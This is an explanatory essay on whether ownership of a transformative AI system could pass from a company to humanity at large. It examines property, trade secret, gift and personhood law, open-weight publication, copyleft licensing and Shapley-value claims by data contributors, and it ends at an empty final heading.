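# Ownership of a transformative AI system by humanity at large: the gap in contract and property law

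## What a company owns when it owns an AI system

Ownership of transformative AI by humanity at large is the idea in AI governance that the most powerful AI systems should belong to all people, not only to the company or state that built them. Transformative AI means AI capable enough, if fully deployed, to change the whole economy and the balance of power between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, uses the term in nearly this sense, for artificial general intelligence with profound effects across the economy, the labour market and national security. Companies that hope to build it already say they are working for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".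 That purpose tells investors who should benefit from the technology, but legal ownership is a separate matter.

Suppose the board of a company that owns a transformative AI system votes to publish a sincere declaration that "this system now belongs to all of humanity." The next morning, the company still runs the same servers, bills the same customers and would take legal action against anyone who stole a copy. For the declaration to be true in law, the company's rights would have to pass to someone else, and a court would have to be ready to enforce the transfer. Humanity cannot easily receive these rights because it is not a legal person, meaning anyone or anything the law allows to hold rights, own property and sue. But the first difficulties are with the words "belongs" and "this system".

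### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that can be separated. The legal scholar Tony Honoré drew up the best-known list in 1961, and *Ownership and Possession* reproduces it: the right to possess a thing, to use it, to manage it, to take the income from it, to have its capital value, and to enjoy security in it (roughly, protection against someone else seizing it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) has a shorter list for physical things. The owner may use the thing, exclude others from it, license others to use it, and transfer it.

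Some theorists reject the bundle-of-rights picture and argue that property is a relation between a person and a thing. Those who keep the bundle usually think the right to exclude matters most, though Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda by deciding what the thing is for. The dispute hardly matters for a sofa, but it might for an AI system, because one group can guard the model while another decides what it may do.

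A company's rights in an AI system fall into three groups. Title is the legal right of ownership, which passes to the buyer in a sale. Control is the power to decide whether and how to use, alter, sell or shut down the system. Benefit is the right to the income or other advantages the system yields. One party often holds some of these rights without the others. For example, a landlord who hires a managing agent keeps the title and the rent but gives up much of the control.

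"Belongs to all of humanity" is also ambiguous between two kinds of property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes common property, such as a park that anyone may use, from collective property, such as a military base, whose use the community decides as a whole. If the board means common property, everyone should be able to run the system, and the obvious step is to publish it. If it means collective property, publishing the system would be a serious mistake, because humanity should decide as a body what happens to it, and publication would leave nothing to decide.

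### The parts of the system

No single right covers a whole AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists the protection for each part: copyright for the code, patents for eligible methods, and trade secrecy for the weights and datasets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Besides these intangible parts, the company also needs hardware, suppliers and people.

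| Part | What protects the company's position | How strong that protection is |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Trade secrecy, perhaps copyright | Good against thieves, useless against a rival who gets there independently; publication ends the secrecy |
| Code | Copyright and trade secrecy, with patents on some methods | Good for code that people wrote, doubtful for code that AI wrote |
| Training data | Secrecy over the collection, licences from outside suppliers | Weak, since most of the material is other people's |
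| Chips and data centres | Ordinary property law, or a lease | Very strong for what the company owns; a lease ends |
| Cloud computing | Contract | Good against the supplier, and it comes with a bill |
| Staff | Employment and confidentiality contracts | No ownership at all; staff can resign |

The weights are the most important part of an AI system, and a company's legal claim to them is the least certain. US copyright law requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights probably lack one. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. The US Copyright Office has compared someone who prompts an AI image generator to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the same comparison could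 fit the engineers who train a model. They also argue that the weights function as the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures, systems or methods of operation.

A reasonable argument for copyright in weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer executes, even though programmers rarely write it directly, and that anyone who downloads a set of weights copies all of it verbatim. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, and weights are not. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether choosing the data, the algorithm and the settings could itself amount to authorship, which *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats as an open question. The paper also raises the possibility that, if the weights are a compressed version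 of the training set, they are covered by the copyrights in the training set, which mostly belong to people other than the AI company.

Europe has a separate right for databases, which might suit a file of numbers better. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from the French law firm Dreyfus, concludes that a trained model doesn't qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* leaves the question more open. A database must contain independent materials arranged systematically or methodically. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, which counts against calling it independent, but the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a topographical map as a database, so the category is fairly flexible.

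Meta's experience suggests that a company may not be able to rely much on copyright to stop others from copying its model. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama model. The copies kept spreading, recipients began to contest the notices, and Meta gave up.

### What secrecy can and cannot do

A company's ownership of an AI system rests mainly on trade secret law. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. The statute does not require a human creator, according to Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024). It also recognises an owner with "rightful legal or equitable title", so a company can hold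 title to its model's weights as a trade secret.

This title does not include a right to exclude the whole world. A landowner can keep out every trespasser, but the owner of a trade secret can act only against people who get or use it wrongfully, for instance through theft, bribery, espionage or a breach of confidence. The statute expressly permits reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival that trains an equally good model from scratch owes the first company nothing.

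Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a better one, is a hard case for trade secret law. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop, while R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reportedly took about $6 million of marginal training compute. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly by distillation. The first figure covers a whole development budget and the second only one item, but the saving is plainly large. Whether distillation counts as misappropriation depends on whether what it extracts was ever secret, since the original developer shows its model's outputs to customers.

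Trade secret claims can also be hard to prove. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot. A federal judge permanently dismissed the case in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets, or that he had disclosed any while OpenAI was recruiting him.

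A trade secret can also leak. After Anthropic accidentally released source code for its programming tool Claude Code, The Innovation Attorney judged in *The Claude Source Code Leak* that the company had severely compromised its trade secret claim.

A board that tried to honour the declaration by posting the weights online would destroy the main right it was trying to hand over to humanity, because that right depends on the weights being secret. Secrecy law would no longer stop anyone from using the weights, but in practice the people with large data centres would be the ones using them.

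The board could publish the weights under a licence that reserves some benefit for the public. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes how customised such licences have become, with limits on commercial use, lists of forbidden purposes and bans on training competing models. But a traditional open-source licence relies on copyright in the thing licensed. Without copyright there may still be a contract, though it would bind only the people who agreed to it. A right of way over a field, by contrast, binds whoever buys the field next. Henderson and Lemley stress that terms of use don't "run with" a model's output this way, and by the same reasoning a duty to share profits may not bind later holders of the weights.

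It wouldn't help for the company to renounce its rights either. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, draws on a Roman rule that a thing belonging to no one becomes the property of the first taker. He applies it to AI systems whose owners can't be traced. If such a system runs on a cloud provider's servers, he would generally give ownership to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. A publicly abandoned system is a slightly different case, but under the same rule it would go to someone who already had the keys or to a government that moved fast.

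### Code, data, hardware and people

Code is a more conventional asset, and copyright protects the parts that people wrote. The human-written share is shrinking at companies whose models now do much of the programming. The Innovation Attorney notes that a US appeals court confirmed in March 2025, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, that AI-generated works get no copyright. It also notes that Anthropic's leadership has implied that its model Claude wrote substantial portions of Claude Code.

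Most of the training data belongs to others. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says it gathers data by crawling the public internet, licensing it from third parties and generating it with models. It declines to name its largest public datasets, saying this information is proprietary. So the company keeps its selection of data secret but holds few rights in the data itself. US law has no separate database right, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping and filtering whatever is available online involves enough creativity for a copyright in the collection.

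Chips are legally the simplest case because they are ordinary property, but an AI company often doesn't own the ones it uses. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investor newsletter Augment, listed a reported chip lease of about $36 billion and a reported contract to buy computing power from xAI at $1.25 billion a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Under these contracts, the company can demand the computing power and has to pay for it. It can't normally transfer the duty to pay without the supplier's consent, so a board that wanted humanity to take over a working system, and not just the model weights, would need its suppliers to agree to a new customer.

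A company also employs the people who know how to run and improve the system. Their contracts may hold them to confidentiality, but the company can't stop them from leaving. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which an investor group argued that departures from xAI, by then part of SpaceX, might call for a test of whether xAI's assets had lost value.

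### The company, its shareholders and its board

The company holds whatever rights exist in these parts. A company is a legal person, so it owns its assets, owes its debts and sues in its own name. Shareholders own shares in the company, not its assets. The House of Lords applied this principle in Macaura v Northern Assurance (1925). A landowner had sold his timber to a company in exchange for all of its shares, then insured the timber in his own name. When the timber burned, he recovered nothing because it belonged to the company. The US Supreme Court stated the same principle in Dole Food v. Patrickson (2003).

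A company is controlled mainly by its directors. Shareholders elect them and vote on a few large matters, but the board runs the business or appoints the managers who do. Fagan gives the usual economic reason: managers with discretion can respond to events that nobody foresaw when instructing them. Bostrom observes that, in practice, US boards can also give considerable weight to things other than immediate profit. But in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, selling substantially all of a company's assets requires a shareholder vote, and a board that gave away the main asset could be sued for waste. So the directors in the thought experiment may not have the power to do what they have declared.

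Suppose a company has 100 million shares and one transformative AI model. An investor who holds 10 million shares is entitled to a tenth of any dividend the directors decide to pay, and a tenth of whatever is left if the company closes down and pays its creditors. If every share carries one vote, she also has a tenth of the votes. She has no right to a tenth of the model's weights. A tenth of the weights wouldn't run, and a full copy would give her the entire system.

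Shares in a company often carry unequal numbers of votes. Bostrom, purely for illustration, imagines founder shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which 10 million are founder shares, and an investor holds 10 million ordinary shares. The founders and the investor each have a tenth of the profits, but of the 10.09 billion votes, the founders have 99.1% and the investor has about 0.1%.

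Anthropic's filing provides for a single share, held by an entity of its founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally but no claim on profits. A trust elects a majority of the directors through another class of shares, which also has no economic rights. Holders of a third class share in profits but have almost no votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit. This status affects the directors' duties, but the company still owns its model weights.

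Control and benefit can therefore go to different people while title stays where it was. Any mechanism meant to make the declaration true has to supply new answers to four questions:

1. Who holds title? At present the company does, to the extent that the law recognises title in each part.
2. Who has control? The board, within limits that shareholders, lenders and governments set.
3. Who gets the benefit? The shareholders, after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes.
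4. Who can go to court if someone breaks the arrangement? Lawyers call this standing, the right to bring a particular matter before a court. The company can sue outsiders, and shareholders can sometimes sue the directors on its behalf. A member of the public who read the declaration, and then watched the board sell the system to a private buyer, would need some further legal ground to sue at all.

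## Whether humanity can be an owner

A member of the public who wants to enforce the declaration has to show that it gave someone a right. The argument that it gave nobody a right, and that no other legal document available today would do better, has five premises:

1. Property needs a holder that the law recognises as a person.
2. Humanity is not such a person.
3. A promise gives rights only to its parties and to intended beneficiaries, meaning outsiders whom the parties meant to be able to enforce it.
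4. Only a few officials or insiders can enforce a trust or a company charter written for humanity's benefit.
5. States hold property for their own people, and no treaty in force gives humanity a right in any AI system.

The conclusion is that no present legal instrument turns a company's ownership of an AI system into ownership by humanity.

Premises 1 and 2 rule out transferring the system directly to humanity, and premises 3 to 5 address indirect routes. The argument works by elimination, so it would fail if someone found a route these premises don't cover. This section tests premises 1 and 2, and later sections test the rest.

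### The declaration as a gift

The declaration is most naturally read as a gift, because the board asks for nothing in return. According to Tushnet's *Gifts*, a chapter of an American property law casebook, courts require that the giver intend to make a gift and deliver the property, and that the recipient accept it.

Intent is the easiest requirement to meet. A father who tells his daughter that he will give her a car when she graduates has made a promise with no legal force, but "I now give you this car" can be a gift. The declaration shows the required intent because it says that the system *now* belongs to humanity.

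Delivery is harder, as the 1976 Pennsylvania case Estate of Evans shows. Arthur Evans gave Vivian Kellow, his late wife's niece, the keys to his safe deposit box and told several people that the contents, worth about $800,000, were hers. After he died, the court accepted that he had wanted her to have them but still ruled against her. The box was in Evans's name alone, so the bank wouldn't have let her open it even with the keys. A gift is valid only if the giver transfers all control of the property to the recipient.

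The board in the thought experiment has delivered less than Evans did. The company still has the passwords, the data centre leases and the customer accounts. The Pennsylvania court remarked that Evans could have rented a second box in Kellow's name or assigned the contents to her. A company can assign its trade secrets and copyrights too, but an assignment needs a recipient. Two judges dissented in the Evans case because they thought delivery should depend mainly on the giver's intent. Even their approach wouldn't make the declaration effective, because a gift would still need a recipient who could own the property, as Kellow could own shares and bonds.

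Courts usually presume that a recipient accepts a valuable gift. That presumption is less obviously justified for a working AI system, which is enormously expensive to run. Some people would want to refuse a share in one, and nobody has the authority to accept or refuse on behalf of everyone else. The gift therefore fails, and the company remains the owner.

The main objection comes from the law on public land. The founders of Cincinnati set aside some riverfront as a common before the city existed as a legal body, and a private claimant later argued that the grant had failed because there had been nobody to receive it. In *Cincinnati v. White* (1832), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that an owner can dedicate land to public use even if nobody takes title. In *Rees v. City of Chicago* (1865), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the public can accept a dedication without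 any formal act, just by using the land. By analogy, humanity could perhaps accept an AI system by using it.

This is a good objection, but it gives the board little help. The Supreme Court described dedication as an exception, arising from necessity, to the rule for private grants. In a common law dedication, the original owner usually keeps title to the land, and the public gets only a right to use it. The public in these cases also had a city government that could repair the road and defend it in court. In the Cincinnati case, the city itself defeated the claimant. Unlike a riverbank, an AI system stops working if nobody pays for its electricity. At best, dedication would give people permission to use the system, but no say in how it develops and no share of what it earns.

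### Property without a person to own it

The law allows things to have no owner, as with wild deer, but this doesn't contradict Premise 1. Nobody has a property right in a deer until someone catches it, so there is no property right without a holder. As under the Roman rule on abandoned things, a system with no owner would go to the first taker and not to humanity.

Roman law also had a category for things that were "the property of all". *The Common Heritage of Mankind as a Legal Concept* (Arnold, 1975) lists the air, rainwater, rivers, the sea and its shores. Roman law stopped anyone from owning these things privately. Such a restriction works without a legal person called "all", and it works well for air, which nobody has to build or maintain.

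Unborn people are a more serious problem for the premise. A grandmother can leave a house in trust for grandchildren who don't exist yet. The trustee owns the house in the meantime, and in a dispute, a court can appoint someone to represent the unborn grandchildren. The people who benefit from property therefore don't all have to exist today or hold title to it, but the trustee must be an existing legal person.

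An unincorporated association, such as a village chess club, may have a bank account and chess sets without being a company or any other kind of legal person. In English law, the members generally own the sets together, subject to the club's rules, or a few of them hold the sets as trustees. This raises the question of whether humanity could own a transformative AI system in the same way.

In Conservative Central Office v Burrell (1982), a tax case, the English Court of Appeal held that the members of an unincorporated association must have undertaken duties to each other, under rules that settle who controls the organisation and its funds, and must be free to join and leave. The court decided that the Conservative Party did not qualify. Humanity is much further from qualifying, because people have never agreed on who controls their common funds and nobody can leave humanity. Some American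 states now have statutes that let nonprofit associations own property in their own names, but these, too, are for groups whose members have agreed on a purpose.

Premise 1 therefore holds for title but not for benefit. The system's owner must be a legal person, but the people who benefit from it can be a loose and changing group, including people born centuries from now. The charitable trust relies on this separation.

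### How the United Nations and a river became persons

Legal persons don't have to be human, or even alive. Legislatures and courts have given legal personality to many other things, so premise 2 could become false.

In September 1948, assassins killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents. It could do so only if it was a legal person in international law, and its founding treaty, the Charter, didn't say whether it was. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court concluded that it was, based on what the member states had set up. They had given the UN organs, special tasks, and legal capacity and immunities on their territory, and the UN had signed agreements of its own.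 It also couldn't do its work if some 58 foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a claim.

The International Court of Justice concluded that the UN was an international person, though not a state. A state has every right that international law recognises, but the UN's rights depend on its purposes and functions. The court also held that the fifty founding states, because they made up the vast majority of the international community, could create a person whose existence even non-members had to accept. By the same reasoning, a body created to hold an AI system for humanity might not need every government to join, though the court didn't say how many would be enough.

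New Zealand similarly made a river a legal person. The Whanganui iwi, the Māori people of the Whanganui River, had long-standing claims against the Crown over the river, and they signed a settlement with the government in 2014. Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* put the settlement into law and gave the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land*, a guide for the public, compares this status to that of a registered company. New Zealand had already given legal personality to Te Urewera, a mountainous region, in 2014, the first time any country had done so for a natural feature.

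A river can't sign contracts, so the Act creates an office called Te Pou Tupua to act in its name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one of the office's two members, the government nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both jointly. The members must act in the river's interests, and the Auditor-General checks their accounts.

The river also owns property. The Act transferred to it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned, apart from things like roads and railway infrastructure. The Whanganui Chronicle wrote that the river in effect owns itself, but this is a slight overstatement, because the river doesn't own its water and private owners kept their property. Te Pou Tupua can't sell, give away or mortgage the land the river received from the Crown while that land is part of the riverbed, but can lease it for less than 35 years.

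One provision comes very close to what the board wants. A private owner of another part of the riverbed can transfer it to the river if the owner and Te Pou Tupua, the office that can sign for the river, both agree in writing. If the land is mortgaged, the lender must also consent. A landowner who declares "this riverbed now belongs to the river" can therefore make the statement true. A company cannot transfer an AI system to humanity in this way because no office can sign for humanity.

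The UN and the river each needed a founding act by people with the power to make law, and each needed someone authorised to speak for it. The phrase "legal person" was less important, since the UN was a legal person even though its Charter didn't use the phrase.

### Whether humanity is a legal person already

Some international lawyers think premise 2 is out of date. The Brazilian judge Cançado Trindade, in *Humankind as a Subject of International Law*, argues that humankind has become a subject of international law alongside states, international organisations and individuals. He points to the many treaties that mention mankind's interests or heritage, and to international criminal courts that have treated humanity itself as a victim of crimes against humanity. One treaty vests rights to the minerals of the deep seabed in mankind as a whole.

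Cançado Trindade accepts that humankind's capacity to act is still emerging, but he doesn't think this undermines its status. He compares humankind to children, who have legal personality even though they can't exercise all their rights themselves. The comparison is fair for personality in general, but it supports the declaration less well. A child can own a house because a parent or a court-appointed guardian can look after it, let it and sue the tenant, but humanity has no such guardian for anything except the seabed.

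*The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration*, by Le Bris, describes humankind as at present a "passive subject", which seems more accurate. Humankind has some rights but, apart from exceptional cases, nobody to exercise them. Le Bris helped to draft a declaration on the rights of mankind that the French president, François Hollande, received in 2015. The draft made legal personality for mankind optional and left states to decide how to enforce the rights. Le Bris thinks that mankind could be a legal person, since companies and states are legal inventions too, but that this status would be largely symbolic without rights and the ability to use them. On this view, merely announcing that humanity is a legal person would do no more than the board's announcement that humanity is an owner.

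Without a central representative for mankind, states can claim to act on its behalf while also acting for themselves. Le Bris traces this idea to the French jurist Georges Scelle and points out that a state intervening in mankind's name often has interests of its own. A government that offered to look after the world's most powerful AI system on humanity's behalf would certainly have such interests.

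Creating a legal person is the easy part. A lawyer could register a company called All of Humanity, Inc. this week, and it could take title to the model weights, hire staff and sue thieves. It would satisfy premise 1, but it wouldn't be humanity, because most people would never have heard of it and couldn't remove its directors. The UN has a better claim to represent the world, and a board could offer it the system, but then the UN would be the owner rather than humanity. Le Bris describes the UN as a place where the differing interests of sovereign states clash. She worries about who would speak for mankind and about creating a "global Leviathan" with the power to do so.

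New Zealand avoided much of this difficulty because the river has identifiable communities that negotiated who would speak for it. Winkler (2023) considers legal personhood as a way to fill gaps in the governance of the global commons, the areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The drafting could follow New Zealand's example quite closely, but choosing the two people to hold the office would be far harder.

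Premise 2 is therefore true for present purposes. Humanity may be a legal person in the thin sense that others can owe it duties, but it can't take title to a company's AI system. States, but not a company's board, could change this.

### Whose property it could be instead

The board might reply that it only wanted the system to be everybody's property and never meant to create a new legal person. Four familiar arrangements might seem to fit the phrase "everybody's property", but they would have very different effects.

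| Whose property | Example | Who decides | What the board would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | The air, the open sea | Each user, for their own use | Publish the weights |
| A state's | A military base | The government | Transfer the system to one country |
| A closed group's | A pasture shared by the families of a village | The members, under their own rules | Choose members, which leaves everyone else out |
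| No one's | A wild deer | The first taker | Renounce its rights and hope for the best |

Villagers who share a pasture can keep outsiders' cattle off it and limit their own, which prevents overgrazing. Nobody can do that for a resource open to everyone, such as the open sea, but people often confuse the two because both are called "commons". If a company put its AI system into a cooperative with a million members, the owners would still be a closed group, like the villagers, and more than eight billion people would be outside it.

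Making every living person a co-owner instead would cause problems under both of the rules for shared property that Arnold describes. Under the Roman rule, a co-owner needed everyone's consent to build on the property or do anything that affected the whole of it. With eight billion co-owners, a single objector could block an urgent safety fix. The usual Anglo-American rule lets each co-owner use the property without asking the others. Anyone with a large data centre could then run the system, while the rest would own a share of something they couldn't use.

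Arnold preferred the consent rule for the seabed and found versions of it in African land law. Among the Ashanti of Ghana, individuals could use land, but title stayed with the community, which they saw as including the dead and the unborn. This is an attractive model for property that belongs to humanity, but it requires a community that can give or refuse consent, as the Ashanti community could. Arnold substituted the world's states, acting through a treaty, for mankind. He thought that a declaration by the UN General Assembly could not create joint ownership by itself. If he was right, a declaration by a company's board could not do so either.

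### Open-weight models as property of everyone

Publishing the weights is the only step the board could take immediately that requires no recipient. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Publication is therefore a realistic option for strong models, though companies keep the very strongest to themselves.

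Publishing a model's weights provides the best case for saying that humanity can own an AI system without being a legal person. Anyone with the equipment can run, study and adapt the model, and the developer can no longer cut them off. A government hostile to its citizens can't easily take the files back either. If "belongs to all of humanity" means that everyone may use the system, open weights come close to making it true.

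Using a model still takes computing power. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The file is then a terabyte, too large for a laptop to open, and if one chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, it takes at least 13 chips just to hold the model. At $2 per chip per hour, one running copy costs about $19,000 a month. Most people will never rent 13 chips, so they will reach the model through a company that does. The inequality is greater than the cost of one copy suggests, because a firm with a million chips can run tens of thousands of copies at once. If the system is transformative, those copies would give the firm a huge workforce.

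Publication also gives nobody a right to income. A hosting company that charges for access to an open model keeps what it earns, and someone who never uses the model gets no dividend. Users could still benefit a great deal indirectly, because any number of hosts can offer the same model and competition should hold down the price. But people benefit according to how much AI they can buy, and a worker who loses her job to the system may not be able to afford much.

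Publication also doesn't give humanity joint control. Each person who downloads the weights controls their own copy and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If most of the world later wanted to shut the model down, it would have no way to do so, and Meta's failed attempt to remove copies of Llama suggests that a recall would fail too. A developer therefore has to make its important safety decisions before release. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test, down from 90.5% without the change. Removing the material was probably sensible, but Moonshot made that decision on everyone's behalf.

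Publishing one model's weights gives the public no claim on its successor, which may not be open at all. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without them, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). At the current pace, a model from last year is not worth very much, so a board that published this year's weights but kept the researchers, the chips and next year's model would be giving away less than it seemed to.

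### Keeping a model open with copyleft

Software developers have faced a version of this problem. If a programmer gives up all rights in a program, a company can improve it, sell the improved version and keep the changes secret. Copyleft licences prevent this. The best known is the GNU General Public License, which the programmer Richard Stallman published in 1989.

Copyleft uses copyright, which normally restricts copying, to keep a program free for everyone to share and change. The author keeps the copyright and lets everyone use, copy and change the program. The main condition is that anyone who distributes a changed version must provide its source code, the form in which programmers write and edit it, and pass on the same freedoms. Someone who breaks this condition loses the permission, and further copying infringes the author's copyright. The author can therefore enforce copyleft against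 people who never signed a contract. A US appeals court confirmed in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) that open-source authors can enforce licence conditions through copyright.

Copyleft software is consistent with premise 1, although it seems to belong to everyone. The copyleft condition has force only because someone owns the copyright and can sue. For many of its programs, the GNU project has asked contributors to assign their copyrights to the Free Software Foundation, a charity, partly to make enforcement easier.

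Copyleft is unlikely to do the same for model weights, because they probably have no copyright. It would still work for the human-written code around the model, which is useful but isn't what people most want to copy.

Even if the copyright were secure, the licence would need some changes. Under the ordinary GNU licence, the duty to share begins when someone distributes the program. A company that improves an open model and lets customers use it over the internet isn't distributing it, so the company can keep the improvements private. The GNU Affero General Public License, a stricter version from 2007, closes this gap by giving people who use a modified program over a network the right to its source code.

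It is also unclear what counts as the source code of a set of weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them directly, but rebuilding the model would require the training data, much of which the developer has no right to distribute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, compromised in its 2024 definition of open-source AI. That definition requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data, but not always the data itself. A rival could also avoid the licence through distillation, which doesn't copy the weights.

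If courts did recognise copyright in weights, an Affero-style licence would be an improvement on plain publication. A company that built a better model from the open one and offered it to the public would have to share the result. This would keep one family of models open, but people would receive no dividend and have no collective say in how the system is used. The company that wrote the licence would also keep the copyright, so it could choose whether to sue over a breach and could sell the same model to a favoured customer on closed terms.

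## Whether supplying the training data gives people a share

The declaration assumes that the company owns the whole system and can give it away. Many people would argue that humanity already owns part of it, because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. If that is right, it matters much less that humanity isn't a legal person. Eight billion individuals are legal persons, and each might have earned a small share of the system by helping to produce what it learned from.

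This argument combines a fairly strong moral claim, that people deserve something from the companies that used their work, with a very weak legal one, that a court today would treat those people as part-owners.

### What people might deserve

The simplest moral argument is that people did valuable work and nobody paid them. Novelists, Wikipedia editors and programmers who answered strangers' questions online wrote text that AI companies needed, and the resulting models now compete with some of them for work. An internal memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 made this argument too, warning that large AI developers were concentrating the profits from other people's labour "while in the long run making the human labor obsolete". The memo became public as an exhibit in a copyright suit, according to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026).

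The claim can also rest on inheritance. Language, arithmetic and much of science come from people who died long ago, and no living person has a better claim to them than any other. In *Capital Without Justification*, the essayist vizierprime adds public science and state-backed infrastructure to this inheritance. For example, the US Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, and Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks when few companies were interested.

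These arguments favour different people. Payment for work would give the most to people who have written a lot online, often in English, and nothing to a farmer who has never used the internet. Repayment of research money would favour taxpayers in a few rich countries. Only the argument from inheritance gives everyone an equal claim, so anyone who thinks the system belongs to all of humanity has to rely mainly on that.

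The best reply is that the knowledge was available to everybody, and the developers did the work of turning it into something useful. Their engineers solved hard problems, and their investors risked enormous sums. They also didn't use the knowledge up, since a novel is still available to readers and rival developers after a model has trained on it. Similarly, a doctor who learned from public textbooks at a state university doesn't owe humanity a share of her practice.

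This reply seems right about ownership. If inherited knowledge gave humanity a share in everything people make with it, nobody could fully own even a bakery. The reply is less convincing about who should benefit. The doctor pays taxes, and she doesn't put the people who wrote her textbooks out of work. A transformative AI system could learn from most people's work and then make their labour much less valuable, which is a good reason for them to share in the gains, whoever owns the system.

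### How large a share

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint product. Each party's share is the value it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the whole product, treats identical contributors alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives each party the same total whether separate projects are divided individually or together.

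Suppose that data and a developer are each worth nothing alone and 100 together. Whichever comes first adds 0, and the other then adds 100. Averaged over the two possible orders, each adds 50.

But the data comes from many people, and the split depends on how easily they can replace each other. Suppose there are *n* suppliers and any one of them is enough to make the model worth 100. The developer adds 100 unless it arrives before all of them, which happens with probability 1/(*n* + 1). It therefore gets 100*n*/(*n* + 1), and the suppliers share the rest. If the model is worthless unless every supplier takes part, the developer and each supplier are equally essential and get equal shares.

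| Who supplies the data | Developer gets | All suppliers get | Each supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 99 suppliers, any one of them enough | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 99 suppliers, each adding the same amount to the model's value | 50 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 99 suppliers, all of them essential | 1 | 99 | 1 |

Real training data falls somewhere between these cases. A model would hardly change if it lost one person's posts, but it couldn't exist if it lost everyone's. Extra data also helps less and less. Suppose value grows with the square root of the data, so that a model trained on a quarter of it is worth half as much. With a very large number of small suppliers, the developer would get about 67% of the value and the suppliers would share about 33%. If the model earned $100 billion a year and everyone alive were a supplier, each person would get about $4 a year.

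Replaceable suppliers can do much better by organising. If the 99 suppliers in the table's second row negotiate as one body, the project has two parties again, and the suppliers get 50 between them instead of 1. Competition between developers helps them too. If five developers could each do the job without the others, a united body of suppliers would get about 83.

In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) introduces his paper *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, which applies the Shapley value to the AI industry. He argues that companies don't deserve all of their income because they didn't contribute important parts of their models, including the public data and some of the algorithms. He concludes that the income they do deserve is plausibly small.

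The size of each share depends on who counts as a contributor. If the public data, the public algorithms and the company are three essential parties, the company gets a third. If the company's engineers, investors and chip supplier count separately, there are five essential parties and the company's side gets three-fifths. Mulligan considers his general point robust, and it's hard to think of a reasonable count that gives the public nothing. But the Shapley value doesn't determine which count is right.

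Mulligan proposes a tax rather than a transfer of ownership. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so it taxes their income, which can discourage skilled people from working more. It can measure an AI system's ability, however, and Mulligan would base the tax on that. In his model, the tax brings relatively capable and profitable systems down to a common level of profit. Companies might then have less reason to build better systems.

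### Accession, mixing and unjust enrichment

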